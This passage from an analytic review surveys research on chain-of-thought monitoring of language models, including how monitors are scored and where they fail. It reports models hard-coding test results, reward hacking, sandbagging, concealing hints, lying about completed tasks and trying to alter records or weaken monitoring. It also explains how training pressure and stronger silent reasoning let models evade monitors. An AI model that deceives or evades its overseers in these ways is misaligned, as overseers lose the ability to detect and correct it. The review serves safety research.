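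Refusing a familiar request almost certainly comes under propensity. Ri and colleagues found that most prompts had the same majority outcome with thinking turned off, so the models could make that choice without writing any reasoning. On some of Yamaguchi and colleagues' prompts, the outcome depended on which chain of thought the model wrote. This shows that the text influenced the choice, but not that the model needed text to make one.

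A model can often judge a user's intent without written reasoning, since Zhao and colleagues could read harmfulness from the hidden state at the end of the instruction. But it might need to reason in writing to recognise a harmful purpose spread over a long conversation or hidden in a cipher.

Choosing to sabotage a project may take a model one step, like choosing to call a tool, but working out how to do it without getting caught may take many. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks involve this kind of planning. A monitor might therefore be able to read the whole plan and stop it without finding any sign of why the model chose sabotage.

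Some harmful actions need hardly any planning. An agent with access to a company's bank account can send money to the wrong person with a single tool call. Korbak and colleagues expect such cases to matter more as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.

### When the task needs reasoning but the choice does not

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring a model's reasoning works when the model needs that reasoning and fails otherwise. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicates and extends this effect across eleven models. However, its hint experiment doesn't show whether a model fails to decode a complicated hint or is less inclined to follow a hint once it has to reason about it.

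Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that a simple division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning is too coarse. A model may need to reason about a task without needing to reason about the thing the monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels, which they illustrate with a model that cheats on a coding task:

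| Level | What needs written reasoning | How the model cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is easy, and the model simply hard-codes the results that the tests expect |
| 1 | The answer | The model has to reason to discover that it can't solve the task, but then hard-codes the results without further planning |
| 2 | The answer and the choice to cheat | The possibility of cheating affects the reasoning at several points, but no part of it deals specifically with cheating |
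| 3 | A sustained stretch of work on the cheating itself | The cheat is so complex that the model has to plan it over many consecutive tokens |

Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning becomes monitorable at level 3 if the stretch is long enough. A model could decide early to cheat at level 1 or even at level 3, where it might choose to cheat at once and then need a long chain of thought to work out how.

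### How much the reasoning adds to the prompt

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use conditional mutual information to measure what the reasoning $Z$ adds to the prompt $X$ as evidence about the output $O$:

$$I(Z;O\mid X) = H(O\mid X) - H(O\mid X,Z).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the output for someone who knows the prompt, and the second is what remains after they read the reasoning. If the output is just a refusal or an answer, and the model refuses with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

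$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Suppose a prompt leads to refusal half the time, so the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. If every chain of thought settles whether the model refuses, reading it removes all uncertainty, so the reasoning carries 1 bit about the outcome. The prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected for closer study come close to this case.

If the model refuses the prompt 98% of the time, the entropy of the outcome is 0.14 bits, and the reasoning can't carry more information about the outcome than that. With a strict early decision, where the model refuses every time, the reasoning carries no information about the outcome.

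Anwar and colleagues also consider an ideal monitor, which has the model's exact probability for each output. From the prompt alone, this monitor predicts the outcome correctly 50% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. Reasoning that settles the outcome raises both figures to 100%, gains of 50 and 2 points. Anwar and colleagues prove that the gain can't exceed $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the information about the monitored property in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). This limit is very loose, since it would allow a gain of 44 points in the second case.

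A small average gain can still matter. If the 2% of runs without a refusal give dangerous instructions, a monitor that always predicts refusal is right 98% of the time but misses every dangerous answer. A monitor that gets the 0.14 bits from the reasoning could catch all of them.

Information about the output isn't always useful to a monitor. The reasoning behind a program might reveal how the model names its variables but nothing about whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues therefore describe a positive $I(Z;O\mid X)$ as necessary but not sufficient for reasoning to help an ideal monitor.

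They also point out that post-hoc reasoning can meet this condition. If the model settles on an answer in its first sentence and spends the rest of its reasoning defending it, the whole text is still informative about the answer, so the measure doesn't test whether the model deliberated.

### Why a real monitor can gain more

A real monitor can learn from the reasoning because it can't always predict the model's response from the prompt. Suppose a model always refuses half of a set of requests and always answers the other half. The prompt determines the outcome, so the reasoning gives an ideal monitor 0 additional bits about it. But a real monitor might predict the outcome correctly from the prompt only 70% of the time. If it then reads that the model must refuse, or that the request is fine, it could get nearly every case right.

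Anwar and colleagues describe a real monitor as working with two approximations. It has an estimate $q$ of the output the model will produce, where the true distribution is $\pi$, and a way $v$ of judging whether that output has the property of interest, where the true judgement is $g$. They bound the monitor's overall error $\varepsilon$ by the sum of the errors in these two parts:

$$\varepsilon \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, q)}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(g \,\Vert\, v)}_{\text{elicitation error}}.$$

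Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an estimated distribution is from the true one. A monitor has a large information gap if it can't predict from the reasoning what the model will do. It has a large elicitation error if it can predict, say, what code the model will write but can't detect whether that code cheats.

This account helps explain why post-hoc reasoning can be useful. A sentence saying the model will refuse makes the output much easier to predict, even if the prompt had already determined it. Similarly, when judging actions, a monitor may find a short admission easier to interpret than hundreds of lines of code. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this advantage, which arises when the reasoning contains no extra information in principle but is easier to decode.

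Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor worse. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, and one of their examples is a monitor distracted by a misleading rationalisation.

### Testing monitors in practice

Guan, Wang and colleagues tested what monitors can learn from current models in *Monitoring Monitorability*, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. OpenAI summarises the work in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The evaluations measure monitorability rather than faithfulness, so reasoning written after the decision can score well.

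Guan and colleagues use three types of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. In one, the model diagnoses a medical case with or without the patient's own opinion of the diagnosis.
- Process tests use problems with a small number of known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three ways to solve it, and the monitor has to find at least one of them in the reasoning.
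- Outcome-property tests check something that researchers can establish from the model's actions or output. For example, if a coding task is impossible but all the tests pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this.

An early decision should make monitoring hardest in intervention tests, where the monitor has to explain why the model's behaviour changed. In an outcome-property test, a monitor can succeed by finding out what the model did.

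To score a monitor, Guan and colleagues multiply its true positive rate (the share of real cases it flags) by its true negative rate (the share of other cases it clears):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 100 runs. A monitor that flags 32 of these and clears 54 of the other 60 scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging every run scores 0. The score stays the same if cheating becomes rarer but the monitor's two rates don't change, so researchers can use it to compare models that differ in how often they misbehave.

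This also makes the score suitable for rare outcomes. In the example with 98% refusals, a monitor that always predicts refusal scores 0, despite its high accuracy. If the reasoning leaves no doubt about any outcome and the monitor reads it correctly, the monitor gains the full 0.14 bits of information and scores 1.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because nobody can tell whether the change in the prompt caused any particular answer. In Guan and colleagues' example, a model picks one of four options. It picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint that points to it. The hint must therefore account for at least this share of the hinted answers:

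$$R = \frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 0.71.$$

A monitor gets full marks for true positives if it reports the hint's influence on at least 71% of these answers, and proportionally less below that. This is a little lenient, because a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks. The example assumes that the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so the hint accounts for 94% of the hinted answers.

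### What the tests found

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers had middling scores. According to OpenAI, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting, even though they couldn't see the tool calls or the answer. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. In a separate experiment, the research organisation METR found that access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the average share of secret side tasks that monitors caught from 52% to 80% (*Early work on monitorability evaluations*, 2026).

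Guan and colleagues didn't test when the models made their decisions, so we can't tell from their results how much of this benefit came from post-hoc reasoning. Their weakest results suggest that quick choices cause problems for monitors. One set of tests gives models tasks they can't complete, such as a question about a chart with the image removed, and checks whether they lie about having done them. Some models lied without any sign of it in their reasoning. Guan and colleagues point out that a model only has to claim it did the task, so it probably doesn't need to reason about the lie.

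Monitorability was also very low in Scruples, a test of whether models adjust their moral judgements to please the user. A model reads a real anecdote and decides whether the person who wrote it was in the wrong. In one version, the researchers change only whether the user is presented as that person. The model could easily make this judgement without writing much, though the test doesn't establish that it did.

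Chance can distort these scores. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reexamines an apparent fall in monitorability on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Late in training, the model was hardly sandbagging any more, so there was little for a monitor to detect. The original method had counted ordinary wrong answers as sandbagging. The revised method uses some of the responses to select prompts where the intervention has a clear effect, and calculates the score from the rest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the released tests and separates selection from scoring in the same way.

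### Informative reasoning that may not be faithful

Von Arx and colleagues at METR argued in 2025 that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) finds support for this in the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of the answers that followed a hint, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the final response did not. In 11.8%, neither contained them.

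The keyword search behind these figures doesn't distinguish between mentioning the hint and admitting to relying on it. A model that mentioned a professor's opinion and then claimed to have reached the same answer independently would still count as mentioning the hint. Such reasoning would be unfaithful but useful, because the monitor would learn from it which influence to investigate.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separately measures how well another model can predict an answer from the reasoning and how much the answer depends on that reasoning. It compares two models on questions where a hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint more often than the other model, in 89.4% of cases, and its answers were easier to predict from its reasoning, but removing the reasoning affected it less. The paper treats this as a limitation of the removal test, since Qwen3-8B depended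 more on its reasoning by a gradient-based measure. A monitor could predict Qwen3-8B's answers from its reasoning without knowing which measure of dependence was right.

High detection rates can also have little to do with the reasoning. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, some prompts stated that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitor correctly classified all 22 selected cases, 11 where the model had switched to the expert's answer and 11 controls. But the model answered correctly in every control, so checking only the final answer would have worked equally well. Li and colleagues also found no place in the network where an intervention selectively controlled the behaviour. The monitor's perfect score therefore gives no information about how the expert's opinion affected the model.

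### When the model states its decision

In the earlier example, an agent reads an email with a planted instruction to transfer money and immediately decides to obey. If it then writes that it is sending the money because of the instruction in the email, the monitor learns what the agent will do and why. The timing of the decision makes little practical difference.

A partial statement can also give the monitor enough to act on. Suppose an agent follows a planted instruction but writes only that it will send £40,000 to a certain account. The monitor can check the account and stop the transfer, though the same instruction might still work on another agent.

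### When the model leaves it out

Zaman and Srivastava distinguish incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, and a monitor can sometimes fill in what incomplete reasoning leaves out. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that uses 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication without writing it down. A monitor that knows the same fact can still follow the calculation. Similarly, a monitor that has read the planted email might recognise its influence even if the agent never mentions it.

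A model can also leave an influence out of its written reasoning even if it hasn't made an early decision. Bürger and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, using only medical cases where the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when it had to answer without reasoning. In one task, the model read facts about a patient and chose among ten thyroid conditions.

The researchers removed one fact at a time and sampled many new chains of thought. They used Guan and colleagues' formula to calculate, from the change in accuracy, the minimum share of correct diagnoses that the fact influenced. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never wrote that either fact had affected its diagnosis.

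Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry seems to have worked through the reasoning, as Bürger and colleagues' level 2 describes, rather than entering only when the model chose its answer. They let the model reason without the fact, then added it to the prompt at the point where the answer had settled, keeping the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

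This is a serious problem for the idea that necessary reasoning must reveal what influences a model. But the tasks were harmless, and the largest of the four models tested had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that a fact could have a measurable effect by repeatedly changing the outcome of close decisions without being a key part of the reasoning. The result is better evidence about subtle bias than about deliberate sabotage, which might take much more planning. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) notes that most stress tests of monitors use explicit influences, so they may miss such problems.

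### When the model gives a false reason

The agent might instead write that it is paying an overdue invoice. The monitor would still expect the transfer but could allow it because of the false reason, which can be worse than having no reasoning to read.

False reasons are sometimes easy to spot. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered a model towards calling a tool, it argued that it should set the volume to 100 because the user wanted to hear a song. A monitor can see that this is a bad argument without knowing about the steering. An early version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes models that wrote an illogical step but recognized the error when asked about it in a separate run. A second copy of the same model might therefore be a useful monitor in such cases.

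Other false reasoning is harder to detect. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on difficult maths problems with a flawed checker, which accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. Hints in the prompt encouraged the model to find the flaw. The model learned to write what looked like a genuine attempt, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. The monitor's accuracy fell sharply, even when the training didn't reward the model for fooling it.

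That monitor saw the problem and the reasoning but not the final answer. If it had also seen the answer, it might have noticed that the answer didn't follow from the reasoning. The invoice could be harder to check, because a false reason for a transfer can be consistent with the transfer. The monitor would need outside evidence, such as the company's records.

Because written reasoning can omit or misstate the reasons for a decision, suspicious reasoning is much stronger evidence of misbehaviour than innocent-looking reasoning is of good behaviour. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but can't provide strong evidence of safety. Suppose agents admit to following a planted instruction in half of all bad transfers, and a monitor wrongly sees such an admission in one in 1,000 good ones. An apparent admission then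 multiplies the odds of a bad transfer by 500, while the absence of one only roughly halves them.

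## Frontier models need less written reasoning

Almost all the evidence on early decisions comes from open-weight models, because a probe needs hidden states and the leading companies don't release those of their best models. Outsiders can't check whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has decided to refuse a request or make a bank transfer before it starts to write. But they can test how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning (no-CoT capability) and how well it can follow instructions about its written reasoning (CoT controllability).

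A model that decides before writing any reasoning can use only the computation it performs before its first word, so its no-CoT capability limits which decisions it can make that early. Ri and colleagues' small models could make most refusal choices with thinking turned off. Deciding whether to cheat on a test, after weighing the chance that somebody notices, may take more steps than those models can manage without text, but perhaps not more than a stronger model can. As no-CoT capability rises, models could make a wider range of decisions before writing any reasoning.

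This is only evidence about whether models can decide without writing, and a model with that ability may still decide in writing when it has the chance. Qwen3-8B apparently did so in Mendi and Bent's experiment on when to speak, even though a copy trained to answer immediately could choose by the end of the prompt.

### From six minutes to forty

In May 2026, AISI warned that oversight of AI systems was likely to erode without effective intervention. It has since used its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that monitoring depends on. Taylor and colleagues report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), presents its results alongside developers' reports on their own models.

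AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, so they don't mean that Astra does 40 minutes' worth of human thinking before it writes. A student may spend half an hour on approaches that lead nowhere, while a model that recognises the right one immediately needs far fewer steps. Skill at contest mathematics may also be a poor guide to how well a model can plan a deception without writing. Still, a nearly sevenfold rise is unlikely to be just an artefact of the scale.

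Other tests of the same model support the same conclusion. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites one by Subramani, in which Astra did well on questions that require chaining several facts together, and one by Nanda, in which it solved complex reasoning tasks without a chain of thought.

### Better prediction, less need to write

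In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for the causes of such changes. They studied pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models, and used no-CoT capability and controllability as stand-ins for monitorability.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

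$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If it is always 1/5, the perplexity is 5, so lower is better.

Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without written reasoning. This is plausible because a lot of text omits intermediate steps. To predict the number at the end of a solution that skips three steps, a model has to do something equivalent to those steps internally. Some architecture changes also improved what models could do without written reasoning. By contrast, reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability.

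The finding about perplexity is awkward for anyone who wants to keep reasoning in the open, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the LessWrong author draganover, collects further evidence of the link and urges every frontier developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has. But a strong correlation is not very surprising, because models with lower perplexity are better at most things and usually also differ from their predecessors in size and data.

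Pachocki and colleagues warn that both of their measures are imperfect proxies. A model might be able to solve a problem silently but write out its reasons anyway, and much of monitoring may already rely on models' tendency to write out their reasoning rather than their need to. A model might also be able to leave something out of its reasoning but never have a reason to. They still conclude that the results together indicate that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

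### Looped models

One architectural change has had far more attention than the rest. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends its hidden states through the same stack of layers several times before it writes the next token, so a result can return to the first layer without passing through the text. If the stack has $L$ layers and the model runs it $T$ times, the effective depth is

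$$L_{\text{eff}} = L \times T.$$

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs through them four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers without extra parameters. A model that can do more sequential steps between readable tokens might need to write less reasoning.

Just before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that it uses this design. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the worry that this is a step towards models whose reasoning nobody can read. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, pushed back in a post quoted in *Astra* (Reece, 2026). He called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. He also said current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor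 of two of GPT-4 in computational depth, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. If so, extra depth probably doesn't fully explain the jump in no-CoT mathematics.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka takes a similar view in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). According to 华尔街见闻's summary, he argues that a more capable model needs less written reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the related model Sol to reach about the same performance, but people don't call Sol less interpretable because it uses fewer tokens.

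Raschka's argument explains why chains get shorter, but not why a model would be less likely to mention something incriminating, which OpenAI reports of Astra. Even a chain that is shorter for an innocent reason can be less useful to a monitor, since Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically more monitorable.

Wang and colleagues tested looping directly by varying the number of loops in the Ouro models, which changes the depth and leaves everything else the same. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt includes the user's correct guess at the answer. A monitor reads the chain of thought and judges whether it mentions relying on the guess. As in Guan and colleagues' intervention tests, the score compares the share of correct answers that the monitor attributes to the guess with the minimum share that the guess must have caused.

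Wang and colleagues also ran versions in which they told the model to hide the guess. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's scores on three kinds of question then fell as the number of loops rose:

| Questions | 4 loops (default) | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

A different prompt, which warned that a monitoring system would flag any mention of the guess, had a similar effect. On the other five tasks the scores barely changed. Lower accuracy in the deeper models doesn't seem to explain the falls, since changes in accuracy were almost unrelated to changes in the score (rank correlation of −0.126). The length of the reasoning didn't fully explain them either. In some of the eight-loop chains, the model left out the guess or treated it as a check on an answer it had supposedly reached on its own.

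These drops appeared when the prompt included an instruction to conceal, so they may have little to do with how much the model needs to write. More loops could make the model better at following that instruction, which would be a change in controllability.

Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were generally less monitorable. That comparison is noisier because the models also differ in their data and training. And Ouro's larger version has only 2.6 billion parameters, so all of these results are weak evidence about Astra, even if the reports about its design are right.

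### Controlling what the reasoning contains

The evidence on controllability was reassuring as recently as March 2026. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, Korbak, Carroll and colleagues describe CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain keywords or ending every sentence with a given word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

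None of the 13 models tested scored above 15.4%, and the lowest score was 0.1%. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they hadn't misunderstood it. Larger models did somewhat better, but control got worse when models reasoned for longer, and one small OLMo model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that somebody was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

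The hope was that if a model can't keep to lowercase, it might also be unable to keep a bad motive out of its reasoning. But OpenAI called the tasks a proxy and said it didn't know why the scores were so low.

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that a large part of the reason for the low scores is the model's habitual first word, which makes the scores less reassuring. Qwen3-32B begins its reasoning with "Okay" 99.89% of the time, and still does so 99.40% of the time when the prompt includes an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write in capitals or in Spanish. An instruction that rules out "Okay" makes suitable openings more likely, but in cases where the model fails to comply, their combined probability averages less than 0.25%. The model therefore breaks the instruction with its first word and often continues in the same style.

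Van Deventer and colleagues then banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word and let the models choose another. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's average compliance over eight kinds of instruction rose from 0.078 to 0.254, while OLMo-3.1-32B's went from 0.029 to 0.225. When the prompt also included an example of compliant reasoning, the averages reached 0.490 and 0.374. Supplying one suitable opening token also helped considerably. These models evidently have more control over their reasoning than the March scores suggested, and a model would not need to change its opening to include something misleading later in its reasoning.

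The gains came mostly on instructions to add something or change the style. When Qwen3-32B and the others got a compliant opening, their ability to avoid a given word changed comparatively little. Leaving something out is a separate skill, and models that were good at adding and restyling tended, if anything, to be slightly worse at it. Across 12 models, the average rank correlation between the two groups of tasks was −0.29.

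Suppression seems the more worrying of the two for a monitor. Van Deventer and colleagues compared each skill with monitorability on physics problems, where the monitor must work out which theorems a model used. Models better at adding and restyling were easier to monitor (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), whereas those better at omitting a word were harder to monitor (−0.55). Other tests gave weaker or mixed results, the sample of 12 models is small, and many of the physics scores were close to the maximum. The researchers treat the correlations as descriptive only.

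AISI's newer test is of this second kind, since models must leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models do this better than earlier ones, though sustaining it over tens of thousands of words is still very hard for them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra likewise reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

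The effect of reinforcement learning looks less favourable than it did in March, when the OLMo model's controllability fell as training went on. Pachocki and colleagues find that such training can increase controllability. The two results don't strictly conflict, because reinforcement learning covers many kinds of training, and training on mathematics problems doesn't reward a model for following instructions about its style.

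Control has also not risen steadily from one generation to the next. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that predates the CoT-Control benchmark, controls its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody had noticed because there was no test for it when the model came out.

### Reasoning under observation

In all these tests, the model is told what to do with its reasoning. AISI limits its finding to such cases and gives no figure for how often models withhold things in ordinary use. There is less evidence about what models do when nobody has asked them to hide anything.

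Some models consider that they may be observed. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Neither observation shows that the model then behaved differently. OpenAI came closer to showing this when it found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them a monitor was watching. A shorter chain of thought isn't necessarily dishonest, but it gives the monitor less information.

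Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. Cheng cites an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, on a small training run that was not part of any released model. The training process had access to the model's reasoning, and so put pressure on it. The share of reward hacks (cheats that earn a high score without doing the task) that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run where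 the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less.

凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as less monitorable than earlier versions. OpenAI says the same of Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, and adds that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, which largely instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. Without such instructions, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did.

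OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides a second line of reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, and AISI similarly expects monitoring to stay useful where misbehaviour requires long reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but a task that needed several pages of written reasoning from one model may need none from its successor. Every rise in no-CoT capability therefore adds to the tasks on which a model could misbehave without having to write about it first.

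## Proposals to keep reasoning informative or to supplement it

If a model decides before it writes any reasoning, a developer can try to keep its account of the decision honest, train it to leave the decision open for longer, or look for the decision in its hidden states. Researchers and companies have proposed versions of all three, mostly without early decisions in mind.

### Leaving the reasoning alone

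Korbak and colleagues called on developers to keep written reasoning monitorable. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, turned that call into four norms in an issue brief with the same title as their paper. Developers should publish evaluations of monitorability, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", prefer architectures that have to write in order to reason at length, and consider monitorability when choosing algorithms and data. Other considerations can outweigh these norms. For instance, rewarding a model for good reasoning steps trains the reasoning directly but might make the model safer. The forum declines to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because doing so would pressure them to tidy it up.

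Training models without penalising what they write in their reasoning would help monitors catch some early decisions. An agent that has already decided to obey a planted email may still write that it is doing so, and a developer who penalises such sentences could remove the admission without changing the decision. But avoiding these penalties doesn't give the reasoning any more influence over what the model does. The forum accepts that monitoring will miss harms that don't require complex reasoning, and those are the cases where an early decision is most plausible.

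*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training only against a monitor that sees the model's outputs, and not its reasoning, can still obfuscate that reasoning in two ways. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to make its reasoning look safe as well. And since each output depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so the training reinforces that reasoning. The paper introduces a mitigation for each problem.

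Preferring architectures that have to write out their reasoning limits how much a model can work out beforehand, but even a model with an ordinary architecture can choose whether to refuse or call a tool before it writes anything. To reduce this early computation, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* that models be trained to end a forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict. The first word of reasoning is very easy to predict in Qwen3-32B, which nearly always starts with "Okay". A model trained this way might therefore compute less at the end of the prompt, where Ri and colleagues saw the refusal signal jump. It might also just do the same work at earlier tokens, and the expected benefit to monitoring has not yet been demonstrated.

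### What developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide monitoring into five conditions and ask developers to report an indicator for each. They class post-hoc rationalisation as a failure of faithfulness. The last column below works out what an early decision would do to each condition:

| Condition | Indicator | Effect of an early decision |
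|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and complex tasks need it | Outside access to raw reasoning and architecture details | None, if only simple choices come early |
| People can read it | Legibility score from 0 to 4 | None |
| It reflects the actual computation | Several kinds of faithfulness test | Fails if the text presents a settled choice as open |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | Can still hold if the text states the choice |
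| The reasoning adds to what actions show | Gap between monitors with and without it | Can still hold for the same reason |

Davies and Bearman treat the conditions as a chain, so if one fails, the later ones no longer matter. That is too strict for post-hoc reasoning, which can fail a faithfulness test even though a monitor can learn from it what the model is about to do. A developer could therefore report poor faithfulness and good detection without contradiction.

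The proposed faithfulness tests also wouldn't reliably find early decisions. The planted-hint test is the one meant to detect rationalisation, but a model can decide early and acknowledge the hint, or decide late and omit it. Davies and Bearman considered 21 candidate indicators, and none measures when an outcome becomes fixed. Developers could add such an indicator without much compute by rerunning a set of prompts many times and reporting how often the outcome changes. A variable outcome would rule out an early decision for that prompt.

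Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues that developers report externally verified figures for opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do between readable steps. These figures would at least give an upper limit on what the model could work out before writing.

Davies and Bearman found that disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 covered the last indicator fully and the other four partially. The companies define and test these properties differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Disclosure alone may not change much. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that it was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors.

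### A safety case that allows for early decisions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For most models so far, developers have argued that the model isn't capable of causing one. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sets out an argument for models that are too capable for that claim. Developers would argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe without reasoning in writing, and that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made one possible.

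This handles early decisions better than the disclosure framework does, because it doesn't matter when the model decided. Suppose a model decides at the end of the prompt to copy itself off the company's server. If it needs a written plan to do so, the monitor can catch the plan, even if the motive never appears in the text. Schulz therefore doesn't require the reasoning to be fully faithful, only that the model can't do dangerous work without the monitor detecting it.

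To establish the first part, a developer must measure the most a model can do without its chain of thought. The estimate will be too high if the model reasons in its reply, and too low if the model deliberately underperforms or would do better with meaningless filler tokens to compute on. The first part fails when a single tool call, such as a bank transfer, is enough to cause the harm, and Schulz accepts that such a route to harm needs a separate safety case.

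For the second part, Schulz proposes tests that give the model more and more help in evading the monitor. The model first learns how the monitoring works, then gets strategies, private space to plan in, and automated searches for better prompts. In earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues, models learned to evade the monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it. Schulz argues that for a widely deployed model, one prompt that enables evasion is enough to invalidate the case, because the model will probably come across text describing the method, including the research papers on it.

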